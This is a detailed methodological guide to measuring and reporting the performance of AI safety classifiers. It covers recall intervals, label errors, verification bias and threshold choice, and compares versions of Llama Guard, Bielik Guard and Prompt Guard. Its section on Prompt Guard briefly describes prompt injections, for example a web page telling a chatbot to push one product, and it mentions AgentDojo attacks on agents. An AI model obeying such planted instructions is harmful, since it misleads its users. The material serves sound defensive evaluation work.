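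Some developers leave out the weights. *Agile Modeling* (2023), a paper on building image classifiers quickly, used unweighted sampling because it gives a fairly balanced set with many hard examples and needs little labelling. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but recall measured on it is a poor guide to recall on traffic. In the example above, unweighted recall would be 213 / 219, or 97%, for a classifier that misses a fifth of harmful messages. A card should state how the developers drew the sample and whether they reweighted the results.

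### Prediction-powered inference

Another option, called prediction-powered inference, is to have a model label a large set cheaply and use a small set of human labels to correct the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic estimate for yes-or-no labels, which is the model's rate of "yes" labels on the large set minus the amount by which its rate exceeds the human rate on the small set.

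Suppose a judge model labels 100,000 random messages and flags 6.0% as harmful. People label another 1,000 random messages and find 50 harmful. The judge flags 62 of these 1,000, including 45 of the 50. It overcounts by 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 points, and subtracting this from 6.0% gives a corrected prevalence of 4.8%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. The human labels alone give 5.0% with a margin of 1.4 points, and narrowing that margin to 0.9 points would take about twice as many human labels.

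A refined version multiplies the correction by a weight, so that a poor judge counts for less. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. It also shows how to calculate R² from recall, specificity and prevalence. For the judge above, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 98.2%, R² is 0.64 at 5% prevalence, but only 0.30 at 1% and 0.04 at 0.1%. When harm is rare, the judge's false alarms outnumber its correct flags, so the method saves the smallest share of labels when labelling is most expensive. At 1% prevalence, the basic version would be worse than ignoring the judge, because its estimate would have nearly twice the variance of one based on the human labels alone.

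Even the refined version can do worse than human labels alone, because developers have to estimate the weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen if the correlation is too low for the sample size. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.10 with 100 labels. Using the same labels for the weight and the estimate also introduces a small bias and tends to make intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other removes the bias.

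In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) extend the method to recall, false positive rate and AUC. To estimate recall, they first calculate it on the human-labelled items. They then treat the judge model's labels as the truth, calculate recall on all items and on the human-labelled ones, and add a weighted share of the difference to the first figure. The classifier's own scores can replace the judge's labels. The human-labelled items must come from the same traffic as the rest, or developers must know or be able to estimate each item's chance of selection. They know this chance if they sampled by score. Zou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and wine ratings, so its benefit for safety classifiers with few harmful items is still uncertain.

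### When harmful examples are scarce, secret or illegal

Developers cannot obtain 138 harmful items for some categories, whatever method they use. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to hold in most countries, and much knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified. When a dataset has a fixed size, Riley and colleagues suggest reversing the calculation and working out in advance how wide the interval will be. With 30 harmful items and an expected recall of 90%, the interval would run from about 74% to 97%. The developer can then decide whether the test is worth running, and can report "27 of 30 caught" with that interval on the card. An organisation that may lawfully hold the material could also run the test and return only the four counts to the developer.

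Merging categories narrows the interval but can hide a failure in one of them, as a micro average can. In the earlier example with three categories, fraud and self-harm together have a recall of 70%, although the classifier caught only 2 of 10 self-harm messages. Merging is reasonable if the categories are similar, the developers decide to merge them before seeing the results, and the card lists the counts for each original category.

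A slice with only a few items is too small to show that the classifier works there. Sutariya and Petersen's software lets users set a minimum group size and leaves smaller groups out of the analysis. For a safety card, printing the counts without a percentage is better than leaving the slice out, because even a small slice can reveal a serious failure. If the classifier catches only 2 of the 10 messages it should flag in a slice, the interval for recall runs from 6% to 51%, which is wide but rules out good recall on such messages.

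### Synthetic examples

Language models can write hundreds of harmful prompts in minutes, which makes it easy to reach any sample size in the first table. But the formula only covers the error from having too few items, and synthetic items can differ from real ones in ways that generating more won't fix. They may also be near-duplicates, which makes the effective sample much smaller than the count.

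Suppose a classifier catches 40 of 50 real harmful messages and 475 of 500 synthetic ones. Pooled recall is 93.6%, with an interval of 91% to 95%. The interval for the real messages alone is 67% to 89%, entirely below the pooled one. The card should report recall on real and synthetic messages separately and base any claim about traffic on the 50 real messages.

Synthetic items are more useful for finding weaknesses. They can cover kinds of harm that have not yet appeared in traffic, and developers can use them to test pairs of similar prompts where only one is harmful. If they are clearer than real messages, as Anthropic said of its nuclear prompts, low recall on them is strong evidence of a problem, but high recall is only weak evidence that the classifier will work in use.

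## What must a card say about how its validation set was built and labelled?

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which items ended up in the validation set. The true value can lie well outside the interval if the labels are wrong, if nobody looked for harm in the items the classifier passed, if someone tuned the classifier on the validation items, or if those items don't resemble what operators will see.

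### Wrong labels

The first invented classifier caught 80 of 100 harmful items and flagged 45 of 900 acceptable ones. Suppose that 18 of those 900 items, or 2%, are really harmful and the annotators overlooked it. The correct figures depend on what the classifier did with the 18:

| The 18 mislabelled items | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | Recall | Precision |
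|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not corrected (as reported) | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| Classifier flagged all of them | 98 | 20 | 27 | 855 | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| Classifier passed all of them | 80 | 38 | 45 | 837 | 67.8% | 64.0% |

We would expect the result in the last row if the classifier and the annotators miss the same items, such as those containing slang that neither recognizes. The 95% interval for the reported recall is 71% to 87%, which excludes 67.8%. With ten times as many items and the same share of wrong labels, the interval would narrow to 77% to 82% and exclude both corrected values.

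In a random sample of traffic, labelling acceptable messages as harmful distorts measured recall more than missing harmful ones does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and the annotators find them all, but also label 2% of the acceptable messages as harmful. The set then has 298 messages labelled harmful, of which 198 are acceptable. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 80 of the harmful messages and about 10 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured recall would be 90 / 298, or about 30%.

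Label errors also limit how well a validation set can distinguish between good classifiers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of a different language task, cites research by Northcutt and colleagues showing that benchmarks become unstable once models are nearly as accurate as the labels. If 2% of labels are wrong, a classifier that scores 98% may be no better than one that scores 97%, because it may just repeat more of the annotators' mistakes.

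Developers can estimate the label error rate by having someone relabel a random sample without seeing the first label or the classifier's decision. Rechecking only the items where the classifier and the label disagree takes less work, but every correction then improves the classifier's measured performance. The word-sense study also describes work by Alt and colleagues, who concentrated on difficult items when they corrected another benchmark but included a control sample.

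### How often annotators disagree

Published agreement rates for safety data vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) converted seven public safety sets to a single flag-or-pass format and had two language models relabel 150 of the items. The models' agreement with the existing labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus that chance agreement. Half of the items were harmful, so chance agreement was about 50%, and the model with a kappa of 0.89 disagreed with about 8 of the 150 labels.

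Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found much more disagreement. They had three language models relabel 32,460 items from nine public sets, and accepted a label only if all three agreed on whether the item was unsafe and on which of 15 categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 items (62%), and human annotators decided the rest. The other 38% includes items that all three models considered unsafe but put in different categories, so the models disagreed about harm itself on fewer than 38% of items.

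Finer labels are less reliable in human audits too. When five reviewers checked all the records of AI agents' actions in *ATBench* (2026), they changed few safe or unsafe labels but corrected the detailed labels of 129 unsafe cases. A card that reports recall by category therefore also needs to report agreement by category. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside answers that were compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

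Kappa is hard to interpret without the label counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) also reports a kappa of 0.89, for 145 prompts, 135 of them harmful. If this kappa measures agreement on whether each prompt was harmful or acceptable, the agreement expected by chance was 87%, and the annotators disagreed on only about 2 of the 145 prompts.

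A card should give the number of items on which annotators disagreed, alongside any kappa. It should state how many annotators saw each item, whether they were people or models, what instructions they had and who settled disputes. Developers should also report any items they dropped for being unclear. Hu, for example, left out statements with middle toxicity scores from one set. This gives cleaner labels but removes cases that a classifier in use would have to decide.

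### When disagreement is information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement between annotators as error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators had highlighted largely the same words, so they had apparently noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence from another language task that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings, which would be surprising if it were only noise.

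*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging a harmful prompt when the instructions ask about the response. The policy may be ambiguous, or annotators may have different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but neither resolves disagreements about values.

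Wróbel and colleagues take this view of the Bielik Guard data. They trained the classifier on the percentage of raters who put a text in each category, so a text that 66% called hateful counts differently from a unanimous one. They still needed yes-or-no labels to compute recall and precision, and set the cut-off at 60% of raters. With seven raters, a text needs five votes, because four out of seven is only 57%. Even with this many raters, the label for a borderline text is close to a coin toss. If exactly 60% of all potential raters would call a text hateful, seven chosen at random would give it that label 42% of the time, and eight would do so 59% of the time.

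The choice of cut-off can affect the results more than the choice of classifier. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts. For most of these, the label came from an automatic toxicity score, and a prompt counted as harmful if its score was above 0.5. They also tried other cut-offs. The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard were:

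| Cut-off for the labels | Share of prompts labelled harmful | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 96.5% | 0.819 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 |
| 0.7 | 24.5% | 92.3% | 33.8% | 0.494 |

The classifier made the same decisions in all three rows. Harsh and colleagues defend 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but all five models in their table have a higher F1 at 0.4. Even if F1 did peak at 0.5, that would be a poor reason to choose it, because doing so adjusts the labels to suit the models.

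One alternative is to compare the classifier's score directly with the raters' votes. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes shared tasks that use the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. If 60% of raters call a text harmful and the classifier gives it a score of 0.9, the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. This measure favours intermediate scores when raters disagree, but an operator still has to block the message or let it through.

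A card can use both approaches by giving the confusion matrix at a stated cut-off, then separate matrices for the unanimous and the contested items. Developers who object to agreement statistics, as Wróbel and colleagues do, can still count how many texts fell near the cut-off.

### Harm that nobody looked for

Reading every message takes a lot of work, so reviewers often check only those a classifier flagged. This is enough to measure precision but not recall. Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias when only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive test.

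Suppose the classifier from the first example screens 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. It flags 80 harmful messages and 495 acceptable ones. Reviewers read all 575 flagged messages and correctly calculate a precision of 13.9%. The other 20 harmful messages are among the 9,425 that nobody read. If the developers count all 9,425 as acceptable, they will calculate a recall of 100% instead of the true 80%.

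Pooling the flags of several classifiers reduces the overestimate of recall but doesn't remove it. Suppose one classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful messages and a second catches 70, including 65 that the first also caught. Reviewers who read every message that either one flagged would find 85 harmful messages. Measured recall would be 80/85, or 94%, for the first classifier and 70/85, or 82%, for the second, when their true recall is 80% and 70%. Both figures are too high by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct.

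The remedy is to label a random sample of the passed messages. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 9,425 and find two harmful ones, they can estimate that the classifier missed about 19 in total, for a recall of 80 / 99, or 81%. The Wilson interval for two in 1,000 gives a recall between 54% and 94%. If they found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 28 misses and a recall as low as 74%. A card should state how many passed messages reviewers read and how many they found harmful, since much of the uncertainty in recall comes from these two figures.

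### Choosing on the validation set

"Optimal F1" is the highest F1 that any threshold gives on a set of labelled items. Google reported it for ShieldGemma in 2024. It is useful for comparing models whose scores run on different scales, but it overstates the F1 an operator can expect, because the threshold also fits chance features of the test items.

Reporting only the better of two thresholds tends to overstate F1, and the first invented classifier shows roughly by how much. Its F1 was 0.711 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.710 at 0.8. Across repeated validation sets of the same size, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the two thresholds are equally good, the higher score exceeds their true F1 by about 0.4 of that standard deviation on average, so a developer who always reported the higher score would report about 0.725. With ten times as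 many items, the excess would shrink from 0.014 to about 0.004.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score can inflate the reported score further. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true recall of 90%, and the developers test each one on the same 100 harmful items. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, the best one would score about 94% on average. Checkpoints from the same training run make many of the same errors, so the real excess would be smaller, but nobody can tell how much smaller from the winning score alone.

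Even with a large validation set, an operator has no labels for future traffic and so can't look up the best threshold for it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that ShieldGemma 9B did best at a threshold near 0.1, so an operator who saw the F1 for that threshold but used 0.5 might get much worse results. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen3Guard, which ranked items best on average but had a lower F1 than a competitor on two sets of prompts.

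With a separate tuning set, the developers fix the threshold first and then measure the classifier's error rates on the validation set. If they aimed for a false positive rate of 1% and got 1.4%, an operator learns how far the rate can drift on new data. When labels are scarce, the developers can choose the threshold on one half of the items, score it on the other half, and repeat with different splits. The card should state which method they used, and should give an optimal F1 only next to the F1 at the released threshold.

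### Where the examples come from

Validation items kept out of training can still overstate how well a classifier handles new datasets if they come from the same datasets as the training items. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. AUC was 0.996 when every dataset supplied both training and test items, but fell to 0.912 when the test datasets had supplied no training items. In pairs of one harmful and one acceptable prompt, the share in which the acceptable prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

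Several of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising a dataset's style. *TRACE* has the same weakness because it drew its harmful prompts from one collection and its acceptable ones from another. Harsh and colleagues took all their acceptable prompts from a single source, although the ranking of the models stayed the same when they analysed that source separately.

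*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026) measured such shortcuts in six benchmarks that test whether general models recognise danger in images. In one benchmark of 1,200 cases, unsafe images tended to be larger. A rule that called an image unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, and only one of seven commercial models clearly beat it. On a corrected subset, the rule did no better than chance. Image size did not reveal the labels to a comparable degree in the other five benchmarks, though on one of them the best model could rank cases well from the text alone, with an AUC of 0.914.

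Developers of text classifiers could run an equivalent test by checking how well prompt length or source dataset alone predicts the label. If either predicts it nearly as well as the classifier does, the classifier's score on the validation set is weak evidence that it detects harm.

Guard models often do much worse on unfamiliar data. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on seven of their nine data sources. Its F1 was 91.4% on about 5,160 held-out items from those seven, but 46.4% on 6,663 items from the other two, ToxicChat and a moderation set from OpenAI. Harmful items were rarer in the second group, which by itself lowers F1, but Qwen3Guard also missed at least half of them. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it caught harmful items equal to 7.3% of that group, while a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 caught 14.9%. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was only 1.6 percentage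 points lower than Llama Guard's.

Young found an even larger drop without any fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones (Wilson interval 27% to 42%). Young suspects that some public prompts were in the training data but acknowledges that the result doesn't prove this. The new prompts were also harder, because many disguised a harmful request as business or research. Some labels are debatable too. One of Young's examples of an attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow.

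When a test does not match a classifier's purpose, a low score can look like a sign of memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, and the JailbreakBench prompts mix harmful and harmless requests. A prompt-injection detector can work well and still pass a plainly worded harmful request.

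Differences in policy have a similar effect. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 100,000 examples generated from written safety policies in eight domains. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 83.5% on cybersecurity but 5.3% on rules from the EU's AI Act, many of which concern conduct that general guard models were not built to detect. The correct label for a prompt can also change with the policy. For *PolyGuard* (2025), GPT-4o labelled each prompt twice, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under that of Aegis, another guard model.

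For each source in the validation set, a card should give the number of harmful and acceptable items, the policy behind the labels, and whether the items are real traffic, public benchmark prompts or synthetic text. It should also state whether the same source supplied training data and when the developers collected the items. Newly written private prompts can rule out memorisation, but only until the developers use the errors those prompts reveal to train the next version.

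## How can comparisons between versions mislead?

Meta has published two very different scores for the same safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. In its 2024 card, Meta reports an F1 of 0.939 on English responses. In the 2025 card for Llama Guard 4, Meta reports an F1 of 61% for the new version, 8 percentage points above Llama Guard 3, which puts the older model at about 53%. A reader who compared the headline figures from the two cards would conclude that F1 had dropped from 0.94 to 0.61, although Meta's own comparison shows a gain.

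### One model with two scores

NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* reproduces the 2025 results without their row labels, but another copy of the card, project-free-llama's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, has kept them. Subtracting the printed differences gives Llama Guard 3's results to within about a percentage point:

| Model and card | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, English responses, 2024 card | 93.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
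| Llama Guard 3, English, 2025 card | 65% | 14% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4, English, 2025 card | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3, multilingual responses, 2024 card | 80.5% | 3.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, multilingual, 2025 card | 45% | 4% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 4, multilingual, 2025 card | 43% | 3% | 51% |

Harmful items were probably rarer in the 2025 English set. Llama Guard 3's three figures for that set imply a prevalence of about 15%, compared with 43% in 2024, although the estimate is rough because the 2025 figures are averages over categories. With the same recall and false positive rate, the lower prevalence would have reduced F1 from 0.94 to about 0.86. The rest of the drop comes from lower recall and a higher false positive rate, neither of which depends on prevalence.

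A different threshold can't explain the English results either, because it would have moved recall and the false positive rate in the same direction. Here, recall fell while the false positive rate rose.

The English row of the 2025 card also gives 13 harm categories equal weight, as in a macro average. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge. Those three categories make up 23% of the average, however few items they contain. Weak results in rare categories could therefore explain part of the drop.

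They can't explain the multilingual row, where Meta averages over seven languages instead of categories. In 2024, Llama Guard 3's F1 was at least 0.834 in each of the seven, so no weighting of those results could produce 0.51. The items or their labels must have changed. The false positive rate barely moved but recall fell from about 80% to 45%, so the harmful items were probably harder to recognize or the annotators applied a broader definition of harm. Both test sets are internal, and Meta doesn't explain how it chose the items, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

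The choice of test items could also favour the new version. Suppose two versions each catch 900 of 1,000 harmful messages, and 70 of their 100 misses are the same. The developers build a new test set from 100 messages the old version missed and 100 random harmful ones. The old version would catch about 90 of the 200, or 45%. The new version would catch 30 of the old misses and about 90 of the others, or 60%. It would seem 15 points better, although the two versions have the same recall. Adding past failures to a test set is good practice, but the developers should report those items separately. Nothing in the cards shows whether Meta added past failures to its test sets.

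### Better on one set, worse on another

The 8-point gain in the 2025 card at least comes from testing both versions on the same items. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also compares the two versions on the same items, using seven sets of English prompts and seven of English responses, with both versions as baselines. But Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 than the earlier version on 13 of those 14 sets. Its average F1 was 75.9 on prompts, compared with 79.4 for the earlier version, and 67.5 on responses, compared with 70.7.

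The Qwen Team makes a competing classifier, and the labels in those sets follow different policies from Meta's. Meta leaves competitors out of its own card for this reason. The mismatch affects both versions of Llama Guard, yet their ranking reversed. Llama Guard 4 may fit Meta's policy better and other policies worse. A company whose rules resemble Meta's could reasonably upgrade on this evidence, but one with its own rules should test both versions first.

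The largest gain in the 2025 card is on prompts with several images, where recall rose by 20 points to 61%. Llama Guard 3's vision model can read only one image, so Meta gave it only the last. The gain therefore includes any harmful content that the new model detected in the earlier images, which the old model never received. This is an improvement for operators who need to screen such prompts, but it doesn't show that the new version is better at judging an image that both can read. Recall on single images rose by 10 points.

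Averages can also hide losses. In the 2024 card, Meta describes Llama Guard 3 as performing better than Llama Guard 2 "with much lower false positive rates". This is true of English, where the rate halved from 8.1% to 4.0%. Across the seven other languages, the average hardly changed (4.1% to 3.8%), and it rose in three of them:

| Language | False positive rate, Llama Guard 2 | False positive rate, Llama Guard 3 | F1, Llama Guard 2 | F1, Llama Guard 3 |
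|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.2% | 3.6% | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Portuguese | 3.2% | 6.0% | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Spanish | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.876 | 0.875 |

A Spanish-language service that upgraded based on the summary might have seen many more false alarms with no gain in F1. Meta reports the results for every language, so a careful reader can see this.

### Bielik Guard: higher precision, fewer catches

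Wróbel and colleagues released version 1.1 of Bielik Guard because version 1.0 overreacted to texts about crime. They ran the smaller model of each version on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users and reported precision, the share of prompts flagged and a false positive rate. These percentages are enough to recover the counts. Version 1.0 flagged 3.67% of 3,000 prompts, or 110, and 67.27% of those, or 74, were harmful. The same calculation for version 1.1 gives:

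| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 85 | −25 |
| Harmful, flagged | 74 | 66 | −8 |
| Acceptable, flagged | 36 | 19 | −17 |
| Precision | 67.3% | 77.6% | +10.4 points |
| Reported false positive rate | 1.20% | 0.63% | −0.57 points |

The paper's abstract gives the 77.65% and the 0.63% for version 1.1, but readers can't tell from either figure that it caught eight fewer harmful prompts than version 1.0. Recall on these prompts is unknown because annotators read only those that at least one classifier had flagged, which causes verification bias. However, the ratio of version 1.1's recall to version 1.0's is 66/74, or 89%, regardless of how many harmful prompts there were. If version 1.0 had a recall of 70%, version 1.1's was about 62%.

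Version 1.1 has 17 fewer false alarms than version 1.0 but eight more misses. It is the better choice if a miss is less than 17/8, or about 2.1, times as bad as a false alarm. The gain in precision is uncertain, with 95% Wilson intervals of 58% to 75% for version 1.0 and 68% to 85% for version 1.1. A paired test would be more informative because both versions classified the same prompts.

The reported false positive rate of 1.20% for version 1.0 divides its 36 false alarms by all 3,000 prompts, but a false positive rate should divide by the acceptable prompts only. If 100 of the prompts were harmful, the correct rate would be 36/2,900, or 1.24%. The difference is trivial here because few prompts are harmful. If half the prompts were harmful, dividing by all of them would halve the rate, and a comparison with a card that uses the correct denominator would be badly wrong.

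The loss was much larger on a second dataset, which contains 520 toxic prompts, 505 of them about crime. The smaller model's recall fell from 0.702 to 0.557 and its F1 from 0.817 to 0.712, while its precision rose only from 0.977 to 0.985. The larger model's recall fell less, from 0.762 to 0.714.

Wróbel and colleagues report these losses and argue that the trade-off is worthwhile because too many false alarms make users lose trust and may lead them to turn off the safety features. They also point out that almost every prompt in the second dataset concerns crime, the category they adjusted, whereas ordinary traffic is mixed. Their argument is sensible for a general chatbot, but a bank that wants to detect requests for help with fraud might prefer version 1.0.

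### Did only the threshold change?

Wróbel and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the versions to a corrected threshold for the crime category. If that were so, every text would have the same score in both versions, and any measure that ignores the threshold would be identical. AUC is one such measure. Another is RMSE, the root mean squared error, which here measures how far the scores are from the share of raters who chose each category. Both changed for the smaller model:

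| Dataset | Measure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | RMSE | 0.137 | 0.128 |
| Main test set with altered spelling and spacing | AUC, average over categories | 0.880 | 0.884 |
| Crime-heavy set | RMSE | 0.236 | 0.286 |
| Crime-heavy set | AUC | 0.974 | 0.959 |

The developers might have rescaled the crime scores instead of moving the threshold. Rescaling would change the RMSE, but it would keep the texts in the same order within each category, so an AUC averaged over categories would not change. According to the paper, the team trained both versions. The simplest explanation is that version 1.1 is a newly trained model whose scores differ for more reasons than the threshold.

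If only the threshold had changed, an operator who wanted the old behaviour back could lower it and recover version 1.0 exactly. Because the scores changed, there may be no setting of version 1.1 that does this. On the crime-heavy set, the share of pairs in which the acceptable item scored higher rose from 2.6% to 4.1%. Wróbel and colleagues fairly regard an AUC of 0.959 as evidence that the model still discriminates very well, but version 1.1 separates crime from other content less well than version 1.0 did.

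The results also come from different sets of weights. For the main test set, the team used models trained on 2,295 texts, which left 4,590 for testing. They mark these models with an "a", as in "v1.1a". For the user prompts and the crime-heavy set, they used the release models, which were trained on 6,285 texts. A reader who overlooks the "a" would attribute the F1 of a model trained on fewer texts to the downloadable model.

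### Prompt Guard: a small change in AUC and a huge one in recall

Meta tested both versions of Prompt Guard, its detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, on a private set of attacks and acceptable prompts. In the card for version 2, Meta reports that AUC on English text rose from 0.987 to 0.998, and that recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. These results are compatible, even though the improvement looks small when measured by AUC and very large when measured by recall.

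The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against false positive rate. False positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the graph's width. Version 1's AUC of 0.987 leaves an area of 0.013 above the curve. Its recall is at most 21.2% up to a false positive rate of 1%, so that strip accounts for at least 0.01 × (1 − 0.212) = 0.0079 of the area above the curve. The other 99% of the graph accounts for at most 0.0051.

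This means that recall must rise steeply just after 1%. If it were r at a false positive rate of 5%, the strip from 1% to 5% would account for at least 0.04 × (1 − r). That can't exceed 0.0051, so r is at least 87%. The same calculation works for other rates:

| False positive rate | Version 1's recall |
|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2% (reported) |
| 2% | at least 49% |
| 5% | at least 87% |
| 10% | at least 94% |

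Version 1 gave about 1% of acceptable prompts higher scores than most attacks. Meta credits the improvement to a change in the training objective, which now penalizes overconfidence on acceptable prompts. If Meta had reported recall at a 5% false positive rate, the gain would have been at most 13 points. Recall at a 1% rate is more relevant to a live filter, because at 5%, with one attack per 100 prompts, the filter would raise about five false alarms for every attack it caught.

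Version 1's performance at low false positive rates also depended heavily on the test. In the original card, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the results for that version include:

| Test set | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same datasets as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Indirect injections from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark | 71.4% | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks from a dataset not used in training | 97.5% | 3.9% |

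The last row happens to have the same 97.5% recall as version 2 has on its own test. Someone who compared only recall across the two cards would think nothing had changed. Version 2's false positive rate is about a quarter as high, but it was measured on different items.

In the version 2 card, Meta also compared the versions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, at settings that each reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Version 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks and version 2 prevented 81.2%. All three comparisons favour the new version, by 1, 14 or 76 points depending on the measure.

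### When the task changes

Prompt Guard's task also changed between versions. Version 1 labeled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. The injection label covered out-of-place instructions in third-party material, such as an instruction on a web page for a chatbot to recommend one product above all others. Meta advised operators to filter such material for both injections and jailbreaks, and to filter users' own messages only for jailbreaks.

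Version 2 has two labels, benign and malicious. A prompt counts as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the injection label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". The request to recommend a product contains no such attempt, so it seems to fall outside the new definition.

This may well be a good decision, since a label that flags many harmless instructions is of little use. But the figures for version 2 can't show what operators lose by it. If the private test set follows the new definition, flagging an instruction that version 1 was built to catch may count as a false alarm. The effect also depends on how Meta scored version 1. The original card has one formula that uses only the jailbreak probability and another that adds the injection probability, and the version 2 card doesn't state which produced the 21.2%.

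Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, calls version 2 a "drop-in replacement" for all use cases, but says further down that it doesn't support the injection label. A developer who had used that label to screen web pages would need to change the code and test again.

### New model, old threshold

Operators often keep their threshold when they install a new version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by Shire and Kim (2026), tests the consequences for probes, which are small linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. Probes take little compute to run, but their scores can change whenever someone updates the language model.

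Shire and Kim trained probes on 4,000 labelled prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of acceptable prompts. They then replaced the language model with its successor but kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates to public models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 combinations of update and dataset, or "cells". For each cell, they trained five probes with different random seeds and split the acceptable prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

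Nine cells mostly cover the step from a base model, which only continues text, to one trained to follow instructions. In eight of them, the false positive rate at least doubled. The other nine cells cover later releases and training steps. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. Yet no AUC changed by more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. Some examples:

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUC before | AUC after |
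|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of these two figures because it is the average of the ratios for each division.) At a prevalence of 1%, precision would fall from 28% to 5%. A card that reported only recall would show recall doubling, and one that reported only AUC would show almost no change.

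This happened because the update moved the scores of harmful and acceptable prompts in the same direction. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but more acceptable prompts cross a fixed threshold. In most cells, the spread of the scores changed too. For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim predicted in advance that the new mean and standard deviation of the acceptable prompts' scores would account for the change in the false positive rate. Estimates based on both were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 cases they tested, which included other layers of the models. Estimates based on the mean alone were that close in only 73%.

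To compare versions fairly, the developer has to reset the threshold so that both have the same false positive rate. Shire and Kim did this for the first group with 1,000 stored acceptable prompts, which needed no new labels, and the average rate returned to within 2% of its target in every cell. Recall for the Mistral update in the first row was then 35.1%. The apparent doubling came entirely from the extra flags, and the probe worked slightly less well on the new model.

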